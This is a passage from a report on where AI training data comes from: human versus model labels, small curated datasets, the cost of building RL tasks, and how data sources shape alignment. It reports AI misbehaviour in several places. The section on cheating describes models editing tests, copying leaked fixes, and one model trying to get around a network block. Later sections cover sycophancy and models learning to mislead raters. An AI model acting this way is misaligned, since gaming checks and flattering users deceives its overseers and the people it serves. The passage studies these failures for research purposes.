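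The comparison with random selection is useful because both methods used the same number of human labels. The claim that 6–7% of the labels can replace all of them is much weaker. Xu and colleagues took labels from existing datasets instead of hiring annotators. They trained a reward model on all of these labels, then reversed the 20–25% that didn't match its predictions. Each "human" answer in the experiment therefore contained information from the full set of labels. Labels that one reward model has cleaned are probably also easier for another to learn. Real annotators would make more mistakes, so a developer would probably need more than 6–7%.

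Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, took nearly the opposite approach to doubtful pairs. They trained a small model, with as few as 125 million parameters, on 20–30% of the human labels and used it to label the rest. They then gave each pair a weight based on the gap $\Delta$ between the small model's scores for the two answers:

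$$C=2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0, and a pair with a very large score gap gets a weight close to 1. Larger models trained this way did better than models trained on human labels. The size of the gain is uncertain because each setting had only one run and a reward model scored the answers.

Ignoring doubtful pairs makes sense if the doubt comes from careless labels or two equally good answers, but not if the pair is difficult and one answer is wrong. A small model might rate two tax memos about equally because both read well, even though only one applies the right section of the tax code. A tax lawyer's label would be most valuable for a pair like this.

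If a model labels 85% of items correctly, a perfect error detector would send the other 15% to people. *ACT as Human* (2025) found that real detectors miss some errors, and that adding a 10% buffer to the human budget nearly closed the remaining performance gap on four of six datasets. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical method for dividing a fixed budget between two kinds of human labels, correct answers and comparisons of AI outputs.

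The information and tools annotators have may matter as much as which items they see. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check three similar batches of preference data under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each. The average score on reward-model tests was 71.0 before the new data. It rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer would need. It rose to 74.2 when they had search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure as well.

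In a separate test, filtering by models alone added 0.1 points, while filtering by people added 2.3. This supports human labels less strongly than it appears to, because the people had tools and the models apparently didn't. A model that could search the web and run code might have done much better. People working without help added 0.4 points, so much of the benefit probably came from careful checking with tools. Liu and colleagues then gave models the human-checked pairs as examples, which helped curate 26 million pairs without people checking each one.

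### A thousand good examples

Another way to limit the cost of human work is to use very little of it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 prompts and answers themselves.

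The researchers used scores and simple rules for much of the selection from Stack Exchange. On Reddit, where popular answers are often jokes, they chose the pieces by hand. They were AI researchers rather than experts in the many subjects the examples cover.

Crowd workers found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also preferred LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. From this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

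If that is right, experts could easily supply enough examples. LIMA's training set has about 750,000 tokens. At a thousand tokens an hour and Mercor's average pay of $95 an hour, writing it from scratch would take 750 hours and cost about $71,000. But the evidence is mostly about how ordinary readers judge an assistant's answers. Crowd workers can recognise a clear, well-organised answer without knowing whether it is correct. They also still preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's more often than the reverse.

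Two projects extended the idea to mathematical reasoning in 2025. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from mathematics competitions, university examinations and other sources, and had Google's Gemini write the reasoning and answers. Software removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two smaller models could solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Only 53.6% of the chosen answers were correct, according to an LLM judge. The researchers accepted this because they mainly wanted the model to learn how to reason.

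| Training set | 2024 AIME contest | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random questions | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 selected questions | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 questions | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the selected set worked about as well as training on the full one and took 7 GPU hours instead of 394. But the AIME contest has only 30 questions, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single question, and the true gap could be large in either direction.

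Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected 817 problems from tens of millions. They discarded any that a mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept those that stronger models usually failed. The resulting model scored 57.1% on AIME, compared with 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples. The number of examples can't explain the whole gap, because LIMO's solutions were long chains of careful reasoning and the underlying models may also differ. Ye and colleagues say the method depends on a model that already learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining.

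Small sets can work for RL too. *LIMR* (2025) reports that 1,389 automatically selected mathematics problems matched or beat the full set of 8,523.

Models and software did most of the selecting in these experiments, although the results are often taken as a case for expert curation. In s1, a model also wrote all the solutions. People wrote many of the original problems, and researchers chose the selection criteria. The process also took much more work than the final set of 1,000 examples suggests, because Muennighoff and colleagues had to generate 59,000 solutions first.

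More data still seems to help when it comes from a strong teacher. A model of the same size as s1, trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek R1, scored 72.6% on AIME, while s1 reached 56.7% even with extra thinking time. The two models had different teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could achieve the same result. Developers also continue to use large sets. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained on 2.27 million examples, more than two thousand times as many as LIMA.

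The few hundred human examples that Banerjee and colleagues bought for up to $1,000 helped little, but this doesn't necessarily contradict LIMA. Those examples were selected far less carefully than LIMA's, and the models made only two passes over them. Zhou and colleagues chose a version of LIMA that had made between five and ten passes over its data, and their model was about eight times as large.

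### Experts against strong generators

None of these experiments compares working professionals with a strong generator at equal cost. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), for example, used synthetic training data to improve models' answers to questions about German law, and describes such data as a robust alternative to manual annotation. But it supports this claim by comparing the trained models with their baseline versions, which shows that the synthetic data was useful but not whether lawyers could have written something better.

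*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a process in which subject experts criticise a model's answers and another model turns the criticism into rubrics and improved answers. The resulting data is for testing models rather than training them, but a developer could use a similar process to produce SFT examples. An expert who spends ten minutes pointing out an error may contribute most of what they would have added by writing the whole answer.

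At $95 an hour, a 15-minute comparison by an expert costs about $24, so the $13,000 that would buy 10,000 crowd labels buys 547 expert comparisons. A four-hour expert task costs $380, so the same budget buys 34.

Even so, experts can be cheaper when crowd workers can't tell which answer is right. Suppose a tax lawyer picks the better of two memos 90% of the time and a crowd worker 60% of the time. If the crowd workers' mistakes are independent, matching the lawyer takes a majority vote of about 40 of them, which costs $52 at $1.30 each. If each crowd worker is right 70% of the time, nine are enough, and they cost less than $12. The lawyer costs less than an equally accurate crowd vote when each crowd worker is right less than about 64% of the time.

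A model's vote costs a tiny fraction of a cent, but a repeat vote from the same model adds much less information than the first. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, the labelling judge's individual votes on conversations matched its majority vote 91.9% of the time. A spot check by lawyers would show which kinds of question the model gets wrong, and the developer could then buy more expert labels only for those.

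## Interviews and experiments on building reinforcement learning tasks

A preference label gives a model one comparison to learn from, while the model can attempt an RL task as many times as the developer's compute budget allows, so a developer can sensibly pay much more for a task than for a label. In early 2026, tasks built by people mostly sold for $200 to $2,000 each. Software can produce coding tasks far more cheaply, because tests that programmers have already written can grade the model's attempts. For work without such tests, like the tax memo, developers still rely mostly on experts to write the grading criteria. Models can learn to cheat on both kinds of task.

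### From a prompt to an update

A task builder starts with the environment. Barber and Denain's example is a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and prices. The prompt might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. A copy of a spreadsheet program or website can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments often hold only one task each, since a repository is relatively cheap to set up.

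Tasks based on vague requests need more elaborate environments. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a task in which a boss says only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to work out from chats, emails and a calendar whom he means and when to go. The builder must supply a working mailbox, calendar and booking system, and reset them after every attempt. Some suppliers instead sell a fixed record of a person doing the job, which can't respond if the model tries a different approach.

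Training then compares a group of attempts at the same task, as with the tax memos. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. In its simplest version, the credit for attempt $i$ is its score minus the group's average:

$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every credit is $0-0=0$, and if all eight succeed, every credit is $1-1=0$. Either way, the developer has paid for eight attempts that haven't changed the model. GRPO normally also divides each credit by the spread of the scores, but that doesn't help when all the scores are the same.

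Partial credit can make some of these groups useful for training. For example, eight tax memos may all be unacceptable to a client, but the model can still learn from them if some meet more of the criteria than others.

### How hard a task should be

A group of attempts with equal scores provides no training signal, so a task's value depends on how often the current model solves it. The table shows the chance that a group contains at least one success, assuming independent attempts.

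| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Based on the table, this threshold seems reasonable for large groups of attempts, but a developer who can run only eight attempts per task needs easier tasks.

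A task that the model never solves may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because the hardest tasks become useful as the model improves. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer might replace it with a harder one.

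Finding tasks in the right range of difficulty takes a lot of computation. Patel and Kourabi report that one stage of RL for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. But each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and the set had to cover many subjects.

Experts also find it hard to write tasks within the range. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes projects that require "stumpers", requests that make a leading model fail. Finding a model's weaknesses takes time and creativity because they can be unexpected. For example, a model may solve advanced physics problems but suggest changing trains between two lines that never meet.

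### What a bad task wastes

Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that tasks cost roughly $200 to $2,000 each. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights.

The environment can add substantially to the cost of each task. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put a replica of a website at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If each environment is used for 200 tasks, the website replica adds $100 per task and the Slack copy adds $1,500. Developers can lower these per-task costs by reusing the environment for later models.

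Training on the task costs money as well. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much a developer would soon spend on computation for each task. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens:

$$64\times500{,}000\times\frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$480$$

Developers use a task in several research and production runs. Training on it five times costs $2,400 in total, more than even an expensive task usually costs to buy. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on a task and then spend thousands training on it.

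The $2,400 was a forecast made in August 2025, and it may be too high. Attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, which gives $480 for all five uses. The forecast uses the price per token that xAI charged customers for Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat this price as the cost of computation because the developer could have sold the same capacity, but running the model may cost the developer much less. If an attempt cost $1 instead of $7.50, the total would be $320. Erdil and colleagues work at Mechanize, a company that sells carefully built RL tasks, so they benefit if developers believe the argument.

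Their conclusion also depends on how quickly a developer notices bad tasks. In a hypothetical example, half of the $200 tasks are usable, compared with 95% of the $2,000 tasks. The table gives the total cost per usable task, including the money wasted on the unusable ones.

| Assumption | $200 tasks | $2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 of computation per task, bad tasks never noticed | $5,200 | $4,630 |
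| $2,400 of computation per task, bad tasks dropped after the first run | $3,280 | $4,530 |
| $320 of computation per task, bad tasks never noticed | $1,040 | $2,440 |

A bad $200 task wastes $2,600 if it stays in the training set for all five runs, but only $680 if the developer drops it after the first. So the expensive tasks are the better buy only when computation is costly and bad tasks are hard to spot. Impossible tasks are easy to spot because every attempt scores zero. It is much harder to spot a task whose grader the model can exploit, because the scores vary and rise during training as they would if the model were learning the task.

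### Quality control and the limits of interviews

Barber and Denain's interviewees saw quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer AI company asked how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't just using language models.

iFeng's account suggests that this worry is justified. One retail specialist had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She eventually turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a prompt so that they would fail it. A second chatbot checked whether the result sounded machine-written. The buyer would have paid for expert-curated data and received something closer to synthetic data, with the expert's name attached.

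Subcontracting can do even more damage. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of contractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. Only the first 5% of the order was carefully annotated, and the rest was padding. A buyer who checked only the first items would have found nothing wrong.

By late 2026, finding the right experts had also become difficult. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huxiu that being a strong Python programmer is no longer enough, and that customers also want to know how that person connects tools inside a company's customer-management system. Mercor sells access to experts, so he has an interest in saying this, but his point fits with what the founder said months earlier, since scarcer experts are also harder to check.

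The interviews are good evidence of what people in the industry worry about, but weaker evidence about prices. Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and heard from another nine in writing. Many of them sell environments, which gives them reasons to stress how hard it is to achieve quality. These sellers often don't know what customers do with a task after buying it, and customers keep their training results private. Nobody reported training identical models, one on $200 tasks and the other on $2,000 tasks, so we can't tell from the price range whether models learn more from the more expensive tasks.

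The latest price reports come mostly from China. According to Huxiu, a record of real user behaviour sold for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan in November 2026 (about $140 to $430, at seven yuan to the dollar). A record of every operation in a complete piece of work sold for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). These prices overlap with the American prices from the start of the year, but the products differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether prices rose or fell. The experts get much less. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay them 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours.

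Chinese buyers have also become stricter. They now compare models trained with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be disorganised. This test can detect poor data that a contractor has made to look good, though it is too expensive to run on every task. Some suppliers are also hiring permanent staff. Erdil and colleagues had predicted a move towards full-time experts, and Huxiu reports that the data company Handshake AI employs about 800 of them.

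### Turning judgement into a marking scheme

A test can confirm that a model sent an email, but not that the email was tactful or that a trip was well planned. To grade such qualities, experts break their judgement into a rubric. Some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria and a few need more than 100, according to Huxiu.

In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, He Yunzhong, who leads research on post-training and evaluation at Scale AI, compares grading models against expert-written criteria to marking a history exam. There are right answers, but every student words them differently. If a professor writes the marking scheme, a teaching assistant who knows less can apply it. Similarly, a fairly weak model can grade a stronger one if an expert has already written down what to look for.

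The hard part is writing down an expert's judgment. A tax lawyer may feel that a memo is no use to the finance director, but a judge model can't apply that feeling consistently, so the lawyer has to work out what is wrong. Perhaps the memo explains the law for two pages before giving the amount of tax, or doesn't request the price the company originally paid for the subsidiary. The lawyer can turn each of these problems into a criterion that a model can check.

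Data companies divide this work among many people. In iFeng's article, some workers write rubrics and others grade them. Others write an ideal answer that meets every criterion, or explain each step towards it in the style of a model's written reasoning. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the criteria for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing models.

Rubrics can work as rewards even when models write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a model-written rubric for each question. The trained model scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. The rubrics worked better if the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer. A good answer can therefore supply some of the knowledge an expert would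 otherwise put into the rubric.

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) applies automatic task building to office work. The company generated tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations that no simple test can grade, and designed a reward for each one. RL on these tasks improved an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks, while its answers became 6.5% shorter. This is good evidence that generated office tasks can improve an already strong model, but the company reports no matching run on tasks that professionals wrote, so we can't tell how the two compare.

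There is more evidence on how accurately expert rubrics grade work than on how much they improve the models trained with them. The 27% gain in judges' accuracy from expert criteria, mentioned earlier, came from a test of grading. A model trained against those criteria might improve by more or less than that, since training depends only on how the model's attempts score relative to each other. If expert and model-written rubrics rank eight memos in the same order, they will have much the same effect on training, even if the expert's scores are more accurate.

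Buyers seem to think expert rubrics are worth paying for. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people wrote most rubrics and that AI companies mainly used human-made data, though a few start-ups had models write rubrics using reliable databases. By October, He saw somewhat less demand for rubrics that grade a written answer, because suppliers had already collected the easy ones and buyers wanted environments in which models act. Sun Yiyou, a researcher at Berkeley who builds professional tasks for testing agents, disagreed. Sun thinks rubrics still capture far too little of experts' subjective judgement. In reply, He largely accepted this and said he had been describing an industry trend.

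### Tasks from existing code

Coding tasks are the easiest to build automatically because public repositories contain millions of past corrections, many with tests. SWE-rebench, a public collection that Kourabi and Patel describe, starts from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Software first discards those that lack a clear description or don't add or change a test. A model then reads the repository and writes installation instructions. Finally, the software runs the tests before and after applying the programmer's correction. It keeps the task only if the correction makes at least one failing test pass and doesn't break any that passed.

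Most candidates don't survive this process.

| Collection | Starting material | Tasks kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 450,000 pull requests | 21,336 | 4.7% |
| SWE-Next | 102,582 pairs of program versions | 2,308 | 2.2% |
| SWE-Dev | 88,000 extracted tasks | 38,000 | 43% |

The shares aren't directly comparable because SWE-Dev's starting set had already passed earlier filters. *SWE-Dev* (2025) describes how a model writes tests for that set, so the pipeline doesn't need a programmer to have already written suitable ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) goes further, starting from a million selected pull requests and using separate agents to build the environment, create tests and write the description.

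A low yield matters little when candidates take almost no effort to obtain. *SWE-Next* (2026) reports that the whole process took 30 hours and produced about 77 finished tasks an hour. The process saved time and storage by reusing one environment for versions of a program from the same three-month period. Training on the resulting tasks improved coding performance with no more example solutions than other collections needed.

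DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying that many would have cost between $4.9 million and $49 million. Programmers still wrote the original code, the corrections and most of the tests, but they did so for their own reasons, much as people write web pages.

Planting bugs in working code removes the need to find a suitable past correction. *SWE-smith* (2025) plants them in repositories that run and pass most of their tests. A model may introduce a subtle error into a function, or software may delete a loop or swap the two branches of a condition. A model can also undo an old correction, and the pipeline can combine several small bugs into a harder one. The pipeline keeps a bug if it makes at least one existing test fail.

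Planting bugs this way produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories and took one of the researchers about 20 hours, or less than two seconds of human work per task. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on solutions to some of these tasks solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from repositories that the researchers had kept out of the training data. But the model learned by imitating solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result therefore reflects both the tasks and a strong teacher, and is weak evidence of how well planted bugs work for RL.

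Planted bugs may also differ from the mistakes programmers make. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading companies to combine both methods in the same environments, using past corrections for realism and planted bugs for quantity.

### Generated worlds and self-made problems

Office work leaves fewer public records than coding, so another approach is to have models build the environments too. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 such environments, covering everyday situations. Each is a program backed by a database, and the model acts through a set of tools. A grader can check the database to see whether, for example, the right booking changed. Models trained only in these generated environments did well on three benchmarks that use different environments, so they had learned something more general than how to use the training programs.

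A programmed environment can contain only what a person or model can specify in code. A search engine is hard to specify because its results depend on the whole web. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) therefore uses a language model to simulate the environment's responses. This covers more situations but is less reliable, since the simulator may respond differently to the same action each time. Unlike a real database, a simulated one might lose a booking halfway through a task.

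Absolute Zero, a method published in 2025, doesn't need a collection of tasks at all. One model both proposes and solves small programming puzzles. It might have to predict a program's output, find an input that leads to a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The model's reward for proposing a puzzle depends on the average share of attempts $\bar p$ that solve it:

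$$r=\begin{cases}1-\bar p & \text{if } 0<\bar p<1\\ 0 & \text{if } \bar p=0 \text{ or } 1\end{cases}$$

A puzzle that 5% of attempts solve scores 0.95, while one that no attempt solves scores 0. The formula automates the difficulty calibration that Barber and Denain's interviewees try to do by hand, and it keeps adjusting as the model improves.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained an average of about 10 points across coding and mathematics tests. It slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. This is the most direct comparison with human-selected tasks among these methods, and it favours automatic generation. However, the model had already learned from a lot of human code in pretraining, and the method needs an exact check, which doesn't exist for work like the tax memo.

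The human-selected problems in that comparison also differed from the ones that companies now buy for up to $2,000, since they came from existing collections of mathematics and coding questions. A fairer test of buying tasks from professionals would train one model on those tasks and another on the generated tasks that the same money could buy, then test both on office work that neither had seen.

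### When models cheat

Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted. It happens with both expert-written and automatically generated tasks, because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Patel and Kourabi describe a robot arm that was supposed to place a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to turn the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of correcting its code.

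Coding tasks made from real repositories can leak their answers. A repository usually keeps a history of every change, and if a careless builder leaves in the changes made after the bug, the model can look up the official correction and copy it. The copied correction passes all the tests, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a real solution. Users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents doing this, according to the US standards agency NIST. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that two thirds of the RL environments released with Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their change histories. This figure is only a rough warning, because they don't explain how they counted and are seeking funding to audit such environments.

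The obvious defence is to delete the repository's later history, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* describes commands that do this whenever a task starts. This isn't always enough. When Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, its developers removed the links and labels that could lead to future changes. Later in training, the model tried to reconnect the repository to GitHub or download a fresh copy with other tools, so the developers had to add another block. A leak that a weak model never finds can become a serious problem after RL has rewarded thousands of attempts to find it.

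Models can exploit rubrics in less obvious ways. Suppose a tax memo earns 10 points for saying that the gain is taxable. A model might write that the gain is taxable unless an exemption applies, then list every exemption in the tax code. A lenient judge may award the points, though the finance director still doesn't know what the company owes. The lawyer can subtract points for irrelevant exemptions, as with Section 355, but must first think of the trick or find it by reading the model's attempts.

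Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task must at least resist reward hacking, and that a grader rarely achieves this on the first attempt. Builders have to let models try to exploit the task, read the high-scoring attempts, fix the grader and repeat. Blocking internet access can also help. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' scores fell by about 15%, according to NIST. Patel and Kourabi report that Anthropic reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, making rewards clearer and monitoring for cheating during training.

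None of these checks measures how much cheating remains. To make cheating measurable, Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public collection of RL environments, planted a loophole. It asked a model to write short texts that met certain conditions and secretly gave extra reward for the word "silver", which had nothing to do with the task. The model began to use the word without any instruction to do so. Because the researchers knew what the loophole was, they could count how often the model exploited it. A builder could plant a similar loophole in a batch of expert-written or generated tasks to find out whether reviewers notice when a model starts to cheat.

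## Experiments on how the source of data affects alignment

When people grade a model's answers, training can teach the model to please the graders as well as to be right. Developers can avoid some of this by having models write and grade the data, but the new model may pick up those models' faults, sometimes from data that looks harmless. With either method, people still have to decide what good behaviour is, and experiments give mixed results on how reliably models learn it.

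### Answers that please or persuade the rater

Suppose a finance director asks whether selling a subsidiary will be tax-free, and clearly hopes it will be. One memo explains why it won't be, and another makes a polished argument that it will. A rater who doesn't know tax law may well choose the second. A model trained on many such choices can learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

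Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards agreeing with the user in preference data that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

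A second test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote thousands of answers agreeing with the user, and the researchers kept the most convincing. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred these flattering answers to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the flattering answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Ordinary flattery is less polished, so the test shows how far raters can be fooled but doesn't measure how often they are.

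Raters can also reward errors that sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which small models learned to answer questions about long stories or to write programs, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a reward designed to imitate it. People then judged the answers, with three minutes per question and ten per program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% afterwards. For programs, it rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

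The experiment had serious flaws, as Fluri, Chandna and Carroll explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was not given the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give convincing answers. Fluri and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer base model and trained again. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward without becoming more accurate.

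The replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't redo the human study, so the other results could still hold. Wen told the replicators that the stories were left out deliberately, since human judges in earlier work hadn't read the full text either. Even so, the original experiment is better evidence of what happens when a grader can't check the work than of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, but the answers contained more empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths and unverified claims than before.

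### Which people, and which stage of training

The best-known case in a real product involved ratings from users rather than paid raters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new reward, along with other changes, probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

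*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applied an LLM judge to three public datasets. The judge recorded how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't necessarily flattery.

| Dataset | Who chose the answers | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
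|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining they were the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, which researchers designed to study diverse values, they did so only 52% of the time. The contrast is sharper for false claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred answers that agreed with them by a margin of 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that disagreed. Human feedback can therefore reward flattery a lot or hardly at all, depending on who gives it and what they are asked. The datasets also contain different conversations,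 which may explain part of the gap.

Preference training may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
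|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validates or spares the user when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three model families and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. Olmo 3's largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on opinions, came from RL with automatically checked rewards.

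But this doesn't rule out human raters as a source of flattery, because these models are a poor test of their influence. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels for Tülu 3, one of the three families, and the labels for Olmo 3's reasoning model were based on which model had written each answer. Yang and colleagues also point out that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had been through preference training, so some of the flattery in their answers could have come from human raters and passed to the new models through distillation.

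### Principles written by people and applied by models

If raters reward the wrong things, a developer can have a model do the rating from written principles, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Constitutional AI* (2022). First, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The model then learns from the rewritten answers through SFT. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices train a reward model for RL. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. (Claude 2's reward model was trained on a similar mixture, according to Sharma and colleagues, so its taste for flattery needn't have come entirely from people.)

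*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes a method that trains a model's reasoning as well as its answers, without a person writing either. Suppose a finance director asks for help backdating a sale to a year with lower taxes. A model with the safety rules in its prompt works out that the rule against assisting fraud applies, refuses, and offers to explain the lawful options. A judge model, also given the rules, selects the good examples. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains a new model on the reasoning and answers, so that it has to learn the rules rather than look them up. Reinforcement learning follows, using a judge model that is still given the rules.

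Current pipelines use models for even more of the work. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 writes documents about the rules in a constitution, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes questions that the rules apply to. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answers these questions with the constitution in its context, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the model's attempts during RL. Human judgement enters mostly through the constitution, which affects every document, answer and grade.

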